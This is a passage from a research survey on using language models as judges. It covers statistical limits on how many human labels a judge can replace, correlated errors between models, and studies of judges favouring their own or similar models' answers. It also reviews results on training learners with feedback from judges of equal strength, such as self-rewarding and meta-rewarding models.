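The theorem often doesn't apply when a judge compares two models' answers. A model's score is then its win rate, which is about 50% against an equal opponent, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The bound $1/(1-\rho^2)$ still holds. If the model wins half its comparisons and the judge errs equally often in both directions, $\rho$ equals $2r-1$, where $r$ is the agreement rate. The judge then needs an agreement rate above 85% to more than double the value of the human labels.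 *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between chatbots 68.34% of the time. Under the same assumptions, 100 human votes combined with GPT-5.2's judgments would be worth about 116 human votes alone.

### What judges save in practice

Dorner and colleagues tested their limit on MMLU by using each judge's answers as the answer key and calculating the largest possible gain for each model. The gain stayed below two except when one of the best models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. The theorem allows this exception because such a judge matches the true key much more often than Llama 2 7B does. The gain was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, and many gains were much smaller. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, no pairing of judge and model reached two.

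These tests are limited because the judge has nothing to check and can only compare the model's choice with its own. In MT-Bench, which is closer to normal judging, GPT-4 compared answers from six models, and the researchers took the majority verdict of experts as the ground truth. The possible gains came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. In other applications of PPI that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

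Newer judges have not changed this result much. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 35 coding agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Each agent had tried to fix the same 250 real software problems, and running the projects' tests showed which fixes worked. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the fixes without running them. On average, 100 test results combined with their judgments estimated an agent's success rate as accurately as about 113 test results alone. The equivalent figure was 164 for older judges on web tasks graded by experts.

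The judge saved even less labelling when Li compared two versions of an agent, which is usually what a developer wants to do. With the judge, 100 labelled coding tasks measured the difference about as precisely as 108 would have without it, and 100 web tasks about as precisely as 130. Two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so a judge helps only if it can tell them apart on the few where their results differ. Many of the agents were weak, so these figures don't directly test the factor-of-two theorem, but they show how little labelling a judge may save even when the theorem's limit doesn't apply.

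### Which models does a judge overrate?

Knowing which way a judge errs would help an evaluator interpret its raw scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on multiple-choice tests, each judge scored models weaker than itself too high and stronger models too low.

The pattern arises because models make the same mistakes. Among 71 models tested on MMLU, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Shared errors were more common between models from the same company and between accurate models, even those from different companies. Shared errors therefore limit the benefit of using several judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found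 that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks a model's answer correct when it matches its own. A weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and gets everything else wrong. If it gives the judge's wrong answer on 12 of the 20 questions the judge misses, it scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model answers the judge's 80 and 10 more correctly. It shares the judge's wrong answer on 6 of the remaining 10, so it scores 86 instead of 90. The judge ranks the two models correctly in this example, but the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 14. A developer who used last year's model to grade this year's in this way would underestimate the progress.

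Li found the opposite among coding agents, with judges accepting a larger share of failed fixes from stronger agents. After allowing for differences in the problems the agents failed, the judges' false-positive rates were 21 to 26 points higher for the half of the agents that solved the most problems than for the other half. Across 20 pairs of older and newer versions, the judges overstated the improvement by 2.8 points on average. In one pair, the newer version scored 0.4 points lower on the tests, but GPT-6 Sol rated it 9.6 points higher.

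The results probably conflict because the judges worked differently. Those in the study by Kim and colleagues graded against their own answers, so they could not credit a model for knowing something they did not. Li's judges read finished code and decided whether it looked right. A strong agent's failed code is probably more convincing, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect. If this explanation is right, a judge may underrate a better model on questions of knowledge and overrate it on work judged by whether it looks right.

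A judge can also have a bias unrelated to its strength. Li had GPT-6 Sol judge simulated customer-service conversations in a shop. The official scoring put GPT-4o's success rate 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the judge put it almost 18 points above. The shop's rules forbade the agent to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this constantly and GPT-4o seldom did, and the judge often gave it as a reason for rejecting Claude's conversations. The official scoring only checked whether the shop's database ended up in the right state, so the judge was measuring something different, though it was perhaps applying the rules more faithfully.

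### Ways round the limit

The factor-of-two theorem assumes that judging is about as hard as the task, that experts label a random sample, and that nothing is known in advance about the judge's errors. Relaxing these assumptions can raise the gain.

The most promising tasks are those where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Dorner and colleagues showed that if the judge makes a fraction $\epsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the gain from PPI rises from 2 to $2/\epsilon$. With a judge that makes one mistake for every ten the model makes, 100 expert labels could therefore be as useful as up to 2,000 expert labels used alone.

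A judge can give the probability that an answer is right instead of just accepting or rejecting it, which gives the evaluator more information. But Dorner and colleagues proved that a version of the same limit holds for PPI with these graded scores. In their test on MMLU, probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B gave larger gains than its plain verdicts, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when the model being evaluated was Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge, or a slightly weaker model such as GPT-4. The gain was just above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

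Stratified sampling divides the answers into groups and has experts label some from each. Dorner and colleagues split MMLU into its 57 subjects, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some of them. But when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the gain from the judge stayed below two in every subject.

One can also form the groups from the judge's own scores. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted answers into ten groups by score, had humans label the same share of each group, and averaged the human labels. Using the scores again to correct the estimate, as PPI does, reduced the average squared error by only another 1.00–5.27% in their main tests, because sorting had already used most of the information in the scores. They also found that a method with smaller errors for each system was not always better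 at identifying the best system.

Experts can save more labels by concentrating on the answers where the judge's verdict is least informative. When the model and judge are both 80% accurate, 94% of the accepted answers are right, but only half of the rejected ones are. Spending half the expert labels on the rejected answers, and weighting each group by its size, makes 100 labels worth about 156 instead of 136. If both are 99% accurate, the same split makes 100 labels worth about 2,500, because nearly all the wrong answers are among the 2% that the judge rejects.

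That result depends heavily on the judge catching the errors. Suppose it still agrees with the ground truth on 99% of the answers, but accepts 60 of the 100 wrong ones and rejects 40 right ones. With the same split, 100 labels then give an estimate only as accurate as about 83 labels from a plain random sample. In real data, Liu, Zou and colleagues found that uneven sampling gave large gains on some collections but increased the error where human verdicts varied despite confident scores. A judge that shares the model's mistakes is likely to be confident about many of them, which makes this approach risky for judges of equal strength.

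An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can do without most of the expert labels. The true score follows from the proxy score by simple algebra:

$$p = \frac{\text{proxy score} - f}{t - f}$$

With a proxy score of 68%, $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, the formula gives 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) showed that when $t$ and $f$ are known exactly, the gain is $1 + (N/n)\rho^2$, which has no upper limit. With 10,000 judge labels and $\rho^2$ at 0.26, 100 expert labels would be as informative as about 2,700. But if the evaluator believes that $t$ is 0.75 when it is 0.8, the formula gives 87%, and more judge labels only make that wrong figure more precise.

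Shen and colleagues therefore let $t$ and $f$ vary within limits, which they estimate from the expert labels. Their method introduces a small bias but makes the estimates more stable. Its average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of methods without such limits, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. The improvements were largest when expert labels were scarce. In these main tests the judges were much larger than the models they judged, so they provide little evidence about judges and models of equal strength.

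Reusing a judge's error rates from one model to correct its scores for another can make a comparison less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared error rates on two models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma came out 12.7 points behind in the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, and 33 points behind after the shared correction. PPI with separate labels for each model got the order right, though it exaggerated Gemma's lead.

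Li found much the same with coding agents. Correcting a new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5, and increased the error in 59 of 60 cases. New labels for both versions gave reliable estimates, but with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only about 5%.

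## Do judges favour their own answers and those of similar models?

A developer comparing a new model with its rivals may have no better judge than the new model itself, which might favour its own answers. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. A judge that ranks its own answer first may be right, so measuring self-preference requires an independent measure of quality, which the earliest evidence mostly lacked.

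### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise news articles. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written.

All three models tended to favour their own summaries. The researchers had no human verdicts for comparison, but they could check the judges against each other. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 30% of the time, and the two shares would add up to 100%. In the experiment, each pair's shares added up to more than 100%, so at least one judge in each pair overrated its own summaries.

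GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its own from those of the two GPT models. The researchers suspected that models favour their own summaries because they recognise them. To test this, they used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. Self-preference rose in proportion to accuracy. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or counting their vowels, showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference.

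In another test, the prompt named the author of each summary, sometimes falsely. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The labels had no clear effect on their preferences in the other collection, or on Llama 2's in either. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that a correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference.

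Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour familiar text, which would explain why they favour their own answers even without recognising them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model gives each successive word of a text a high probability. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it writes by choosing words to which it gives a high probability.

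The researchers tested six small open models on conversations from Chatbot Arena. Most of the models favoured low-perplexity answers, and four did so more strongly than human users. The researchers then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. For four of the six models, the results were similar when the difference in perplexity was the same, so authorship itself seemed to have no additional effect. They could not run this test on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because they had no access to its perplexity values.

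These explanations have different implications for other models' answers. A judge that rewards only what it recognises as its own would not favour them, but a judge that rewards familiarity would also favour answers from models that write in a similar way. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the answers affects the bias. In that study, rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half, according to the literature review in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026).

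### Deserved and undeserved votes

Wataoka and colleagues also compared eight judges' choices with those of Chatbot Arena users. When users preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 as judge agreed 94.5% of the time. When users preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The researchers used the difference between these rates to measure self-preference. GPT-4's difference, 52 percentage points, was the largest of the eight.

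However, a judge with no self-preference can also produce such a difference, because users preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons and single votes are noisy. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 comparisons, and users vote for the better answer 90% of the time. They vote for GPT-4's answer 860 times, and it is better in 855 of those cases. They vote against it 140 times, although it is better in 95 of those cases. A judge that was always right would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it, a difference of 67 points.

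Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the votes that a judge's own answer deserves from those it doesn't. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is really better. Let $d$ be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better, and $u$ the same probability when it is worse. The earlier formula for judge bias then gives the judge's bias toward itself:

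$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-d)$$

The two terms can cancel. Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 80% of comparisons, and the judge votes for it 90% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. The judge then votes for its own answer in 80% of comparisons, which matches how often that answer is better, even though some of those votes are undeserved. The researchers therefore focus on $u$, the rate of undeserved votes.

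A high $u$ doesn't prove favouritism either. It is measured only on questions where the judge's own answer lost, and models often judge badly on questions they can't answer well. A judge that guessed every time would vote for its own losing answer on half of these questions.

### Replacing the judge's own answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control that replaces the judge's own answer and keeps everything else the same. For example, when Qwen2.5 32B's answer to a question has lost to Llama 3.1 70B's, they record how likely Qwen, as judge, is to vote for its own losing answer. They then replace Qwen's answer with a third model's answer to the same question that also lost to Llama's, and record how likely Qwen is to vote for that one.

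The question is just as hard and a vote for the replacement answer is just as undeserved, but Qwen is no longer judging its own answer. Subtracting the new probability from the original one gives the extra probability that Qwen assigns to its own answer. The researchers average this difference over all such questions, and over several replacement answers where they exist, and test whether the average is greater than zero.

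They reran experiments from four earlier papers in this way, including the one on news summaries, making 37,448 comparisons in all. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, with Llama 3.1 70B as the opponent.

| Judge | Chance of voting for its own losing answer | Chance of voting for another model's losing answer | Excess (points) |
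|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The largest judge was about twice as likely to vote for a losing answer if the answer was its own. This tendency is statistically significant for both the 14B and the 32B model. Self-preference seems to shrink as judges get larger if only the raw rates are compared, because the smallest judges made far more mistakes overall. They were close to guessing, whoever had written the answer.

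Across the experiments, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The paper's introduction and conclusion give the figure this way, and the detailed results fit that reading, although the abstract can be read as saying that the results that stay significant account for 89.6%.

The average makes the remaining bias look smaller than it often is, because it includes drops of more than 100% from judges that were less likely to vote for their own losing answers than for other models'. Self-preference stayed significant in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, and in those 28 the average drop was about 75%.

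The results changed most for news summaries, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own losing summaries than for the replacements. But the replacements came from newer models, and GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, so some of the reversal may have occurred because the replacements were better written.

That points to a weakness of the control, which ensures that both answers lost but not that they lost by the same margin. A strong judge's losing answers may be nearly as good as the winner's, while the replacements may be clearly worse. Roytburg and colleagues checked this on mathematics, code and exam questions by using only replacements from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B's excess fell from 11.6 points to 3.9, with a standard error of 3.9, so the remaining excess may be zero. The 72B model's fell from 12.8 to 7.9.

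A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it would rate that answer as correct whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers used only replacements that reached the same wrong answer by different reasoning. Eight of the 11 judges then showed no excess. The other three, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, showed excesses of 8 to 13 points. These three large models provide the study's best evidence of favouritism that cannot be explained by the judge rating the same wrong answer as correct.

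### Later results that disagree

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found a more persistent bias. Their judges checked each answer against one criterion at a time, such as containing no commas or, for code, passing a particular test. A program determined the correct verdicts. The researchers divided a judge's false-positive rate on its own answers by its average false-positive rate on answers from unrelated model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

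On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, eight of 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. Six of those ratios were between 1.2 and 2.2, but GPT-oss-120B's was 6.0 and GPT-5's was 20.2. On IFEval, a test of following simple instructions, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because 97% of its verdicts on the code were correct. GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failing code, so the ratio's denominator is very small. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues allowed for this by comparing code only within groups that the 12 judges collectively found about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups, while GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest one.

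They also asked the nine judges with public weights whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for the others. Familiarity explained less, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the answers with the lowest perplexity. These results suggest that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them, although the answers they recognise may differ from the rest in other ways.

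Shared misconceptions could still account for part of the bias. A model that misreads a programming problem will write code for the wrong problem, and may then repeat the mistake as a judge and accept that code. Comparing equally hard answers doesn't rule this out, because other models' failing code may rest on different misreadings.

Żatuchin found no detectable self-preference in data from *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025). In that experiment, five models described products, research papers and films, and the same five then chose between each model-written description and a human-written one. Żatuchin tested whether a model chose its own descriptions more often than expected, given how often all five models chose those descriptions and how often that model chose model-written text in general.

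Across 21,828 choices, the difference was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). A difference of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but one below 3 could easily have gone undetected. The five models did all favour model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, discloses that the question bears on its business.

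The two studies probably disagree mainly because they examined different kinds of answer. Pombal and colleagues counted only failures, where a misconception shared by writer and judge matters most. In the descriptions, the human and the model present the same facts, so a judge has little to get wrong. Żatuchin also found a difference of 14.8 points when running the same analysis on data from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), in which models answered questions using passages that they or other models had written. In that experiment, a model's own passage restates what the model has already learned, so favouring it may only reflect consistency.

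The judges also faced different choices. The five models always chose between a model's text and a person's, never between their own text and another model's. A slight preference for their own style over another model's might hardly show when they much prefer both to the human text.

The age of the models explains less. Pombal and colleagues tested GPT-5, while all five models in the reanalysis date from 2024 or earlier. But Roytburg and colleagues found an excess in one of those five, Qwen2.5 72B.

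Judges may also differ in whether they favour their own answers. Żatuchin reports that Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. An average near zero can therefore hide strong biases in opposite directions, so a developer needs to test the particular judge it plans to use.

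The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to hide who wrote the work being judged. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges had no information about authorship. Judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

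*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the bias even when the models' names were hidden. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing the names reduced the effect by about 8%. This measure again cannot distinguish a judge that favours its own work from one that agrees with the medical opinion in the answer.

### Judges and similar models

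Choosing a different model as judge rules out self-preference in the strict sense. But if judges reward familiar text or shared beliefs, they should also favour other models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of how alike two models are on multiple-choice questions. Simple agreement won't do, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Their measure, called CAPA, is the agreement beyond what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

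$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{k-1}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $k$ is the number of options. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. If there are four options and two models each give the correct one an average probability of 80%, they should agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.28. A $\kappa_p$ of zero means that the models agree no more than they would by chance, and higher values mean that they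 make more of the same mistakes.

Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models also resemble good judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

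Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to favour candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes could produce the same scores without any such preference, because a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Judges also inflate the scores of weaker models in this way. An answer key would correct scores inflated by shared mistakes, but might not correct those inflated by a preference for the model's style.

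Judges favour answers from models in their own family, which are often similar to them. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Żatuchin reports that answers from the judge's own family gained 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own answers and the results were adjusted for how well each family's answers did in general. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5's false-positive rate on failing code by GPT-oss-120B, also from OpenAI, was 11.9 times its rate for unrelated models. A model can also come to resemble a judge by training on the judge's output, which leads to a problem called preference leakage.

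It may be getting harder to find a judge that is both strong and different from the model it judges. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The finding agrees with Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors.

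Judges from 2026 also make many of the same mistakes as each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a classifier that outputs only probabilities for the permitted verdicts. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may come from the human labels, because the raters may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions didn't state.

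### When judge and learner are equally strong

A small bias rarely changes the result when one model is far better than another. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points, after allowing for how lenient it was in general. GPT-5 led the next model by eight points on the reference scores, so it would have come first anyway. The same bias would decide the ranking of models one or two points apart.

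In training, similarity may limit what the annotator can teach. Goel and colleagues trained models with seven to nine billion weights on labels from models with one to three billion, which had first been trained for the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less alike, even after controlling for the difference in accuracy between them. The researchers could not make a model less similar without also making it worse, so this is a correlation and may have other causes. The smaller models also provided answers to copy rather than judging the larger models' answers. Still, the result fits the earlier point that a judge can only correct mistakes it doesn't share.

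When a model judges pairs of its own answers, a general preference for its own work doesn't change which answer wins if it raises both scores equally. GRPO likewise removes any bonus shared by all the answers in a group. The preference can do more harm when the judge can only accept or reject, because it may lead the judge to accept every answer in a group, and the model then learns nothing from that group.

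A preference for familiar text doesn't cancel in this way, because some of the learner's answers are more familiar to it than others. If the familiarity explanation is right, a judge that is a copy of the learner will lean toward whichever of two answers the learner was already more likely to write. Shared beliefs have the same effect, since a learner that usually writes "Jacob Zuma" and rarely "Cyril Ramaphosa" will probably also prefer "Jacob Zuma" when it judges between the two.

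## Does a learner improve on feedback from a model of its own strength?

A learner that shares its judge's mistaken beliefs may become more confident in them. In most experiments that trained such a learner, it improved. However, some of the judges had help that the learner lacked, and in several studies another language model measured the outcome.

### A judge of the same size

Lee and colleagues provide the best early evidence because they had people evaluate the results. Their learner was PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest of three Google models in the study. They first trained it to imitate summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it on a judge's feedback. People ranked its summaries against those from the model before the feedback training.

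The trained models wrote longer summaries. With the large judge, for example, the average length rose from 132 to 164 characters. Longer summaries tend to win votes, so the last column estimates the win rate for summaries of equal length.

| Source of feedback | Win rate over the starting model | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| People, through a reward model | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 Large, through a reward model | 71% | 59% |
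| PaLM 2 Extra-Small, through a reward model | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small, scoring directly | 74% | 65% |

The small judge did nearly as well as the large one, and the difference between 71% and 68% may be due to chance (p = 0.07). After the adjustment for length, the two did equally well.

This is surprising because the small judge was poor. It agreed with people's preferences on 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large judge. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, it chose the same position in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. Averaging its verdicts over both orders removes much of that bias, and the weak signal that remained was evidently enough for the learner to improve.

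The small judge worked best when it scored each summary directly during training, without a reward model. People preferred the resulting learner's summaries 60% of the time over those from a learner trained with the same judge and a reward model. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because a reward model is only a copy of the judge's preferences and becomes outdated as the learner's writing changes.

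However, the small judge and the learner were not exactly equal, because only the learner had been trained to imitate Reddit users, whose summaries were not very good. People preferred summaries from the model trained with the large judge to the Reddit users' own 79% of the time. The small judge may therefore have had information about good summaries that the learner lacked.

The experiment on helpful dialogue removes this difference, because the same checkpoint was both the judge and the starting learner. People preferred the trained model's replies to the original's 66% of the time. Length is probably not the main reason, since adjusting for it lowered the win rate only from 63% to 61% when the large judge supplied the feedback for dialogue.

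The learner still had a little outside help. The researchers chose which version to keep from four that had earned high rewards. They had a language model compare these versions' replies with the original's, and they read about a dozen examples themselves.

### Repeating the process

Lee and colleagues kept their judge frozen. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge change with the learner and repeated the training. They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 answers written by people. They also gave it 1,630 examples of how to mark an answer out of five, keeping only examples whose marks agreed with people's rankings. Each later round had five steps:

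1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The learner writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model marks each answer three times, giving up to one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers average the three marks.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest marks become a preference pair, unless their marks are equal.
5. DPO trains the learner on these pairs, and the new model becomes both learner and judge for the next round.

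The first of these rounds used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The learner's win rate rose from 9.9% before self-judging to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and found the same trend.

GPT-4 and the researchers preferred the learner's later answers, but those gains are hard to interpret because the average answer more than doubled in length. Accuracy did not improve on tests with answer keys. Over the two rounds, it fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics and from 35.5% to 31.9% on the factual questions in Natural Questions. Yuan and colleagues point out that their training prompts had little to do with such tests, and suggest that the method mainly helps a model use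 knowledge it already has.

The model also became a better judge, mostly because it was trained on examples based on people's rankings. Before it saw those examples, it agreed with people about which of two answers was better 65.1% of the time. The examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-judging added three more points. The researchers also relied on another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training in each round.

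### Training the judge as well

That process doesn't train the model to judge, so any improvement in its judging is a side effect. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta and two universities added a step that trains the model's judging. They also tried to stop answers from growing longer.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model that could already follow instructions, and trained it on examples of marking. Then, in each round, the model wrote seven answers to each prompt and marked each answer 11 times. To control length, they chose the shortest answer with marks near the top as the winner and the longest with marks near the bottom as the loser.

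The extra step gave the model a third role, as a meta-judge. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer on which the model's scores varied most. The model compared its own judgments of that answer in pairs and chose the one it considered more accurate. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to produce judgments like the winners. They did this in the first two of four rounds, and trained the model only on answering in the last two.

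GPT-4 again compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. These win rates are adjusted for length:

| | Self-judging only | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The answers stayed close to 2,000 characters, so this improvement doesn't come from longer answers. Self-judging alone accounts for 10 of the 14 points.

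The evidence that the meta-judge helped is weaker. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with it and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about two points. After four rounds, the model's choice of its best and worst answers agreed with GPT-4's verdict 64.5% of the time with the meta-judge and 64.4% without it. On a fixed set of 170 pairs, agreement was 57.4% with the meta-judge and 53.0% without it, a difference of about eight pairs. Agreement with people's rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

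The meta-judge also developed a bias toward judgments that gave higher marks, preferring them 97.7% of the time after one round of training, up from 63.0%. The judge therefore learned to give higher marks. Its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, which left less room to tell good answers apart.

A bigger annotator did not always give better results. When the researchers replaced the model's own marks with marks from Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times its size, the win rate after the first round was 24.6% instead of 27.9%. They suspect this reward model favoured long answers.

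### When the learner has already imitated the judge

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suggest that AI feedback may improve learners only by making up for a weak teacher earlier in training. At the time, learners often imitated answers from GPT-3.5, then learned from the preferences of GPT-4, a stronger model.

To test this, the researchers trained several open models on the same collection of prompts. In the usual arrangement, the learner imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the rest, GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the learner, and DPO trained the learner on the verdicts. This raised most learners' win rate over an older OpenAI model by more than ten points. But models that imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better. When the same model, either GPT-4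 or Claude, was both teacher and judge, the preference stage added little or nothing.

The result is more striking because the judge in training also measured the outcome, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a simulation of a prompt with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the learner's around the 40th. The learner improves when a perfect judge compares pairs of its answers, but hardly any of those answers are excellent, so it improves less than it would by imitating the teacher. Learning from preferences could work better than imitation if some of the learner's own answers were better than the teacher's usual ones.

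Sharma and colleagues matched the judge's strength to the teacher's rather than the learner's. Their judge, GPT-4, was far stronger than every model it trained, so their experiments don't directly test how much a learner can improve with a judge of equal strength. Their results therefore don't necessarily conflict with the success that Lee and colleagues had with such a judge.

They do suggest another explanation for the summaries. In that experiment, the learner first imitated summaries by Reddit users, who were in effect weak teachers. If it had first imitated summaries written by its judge instead, it might have started at a higher level and gained less from the judge's preferences. The main experiments by Lee and colleagues did not include this comparison.

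The dialogue result is harder to explain this way. The judge and the starting learner were the same checkpoint, so imitating the judge's answers would have barely changed the learner. People still preferred the trained version 66% of the time. This result counts against Sharma and colleagues' hypothesis if the hypothesis is that AI feedback works only when the judge is better than the teacher.

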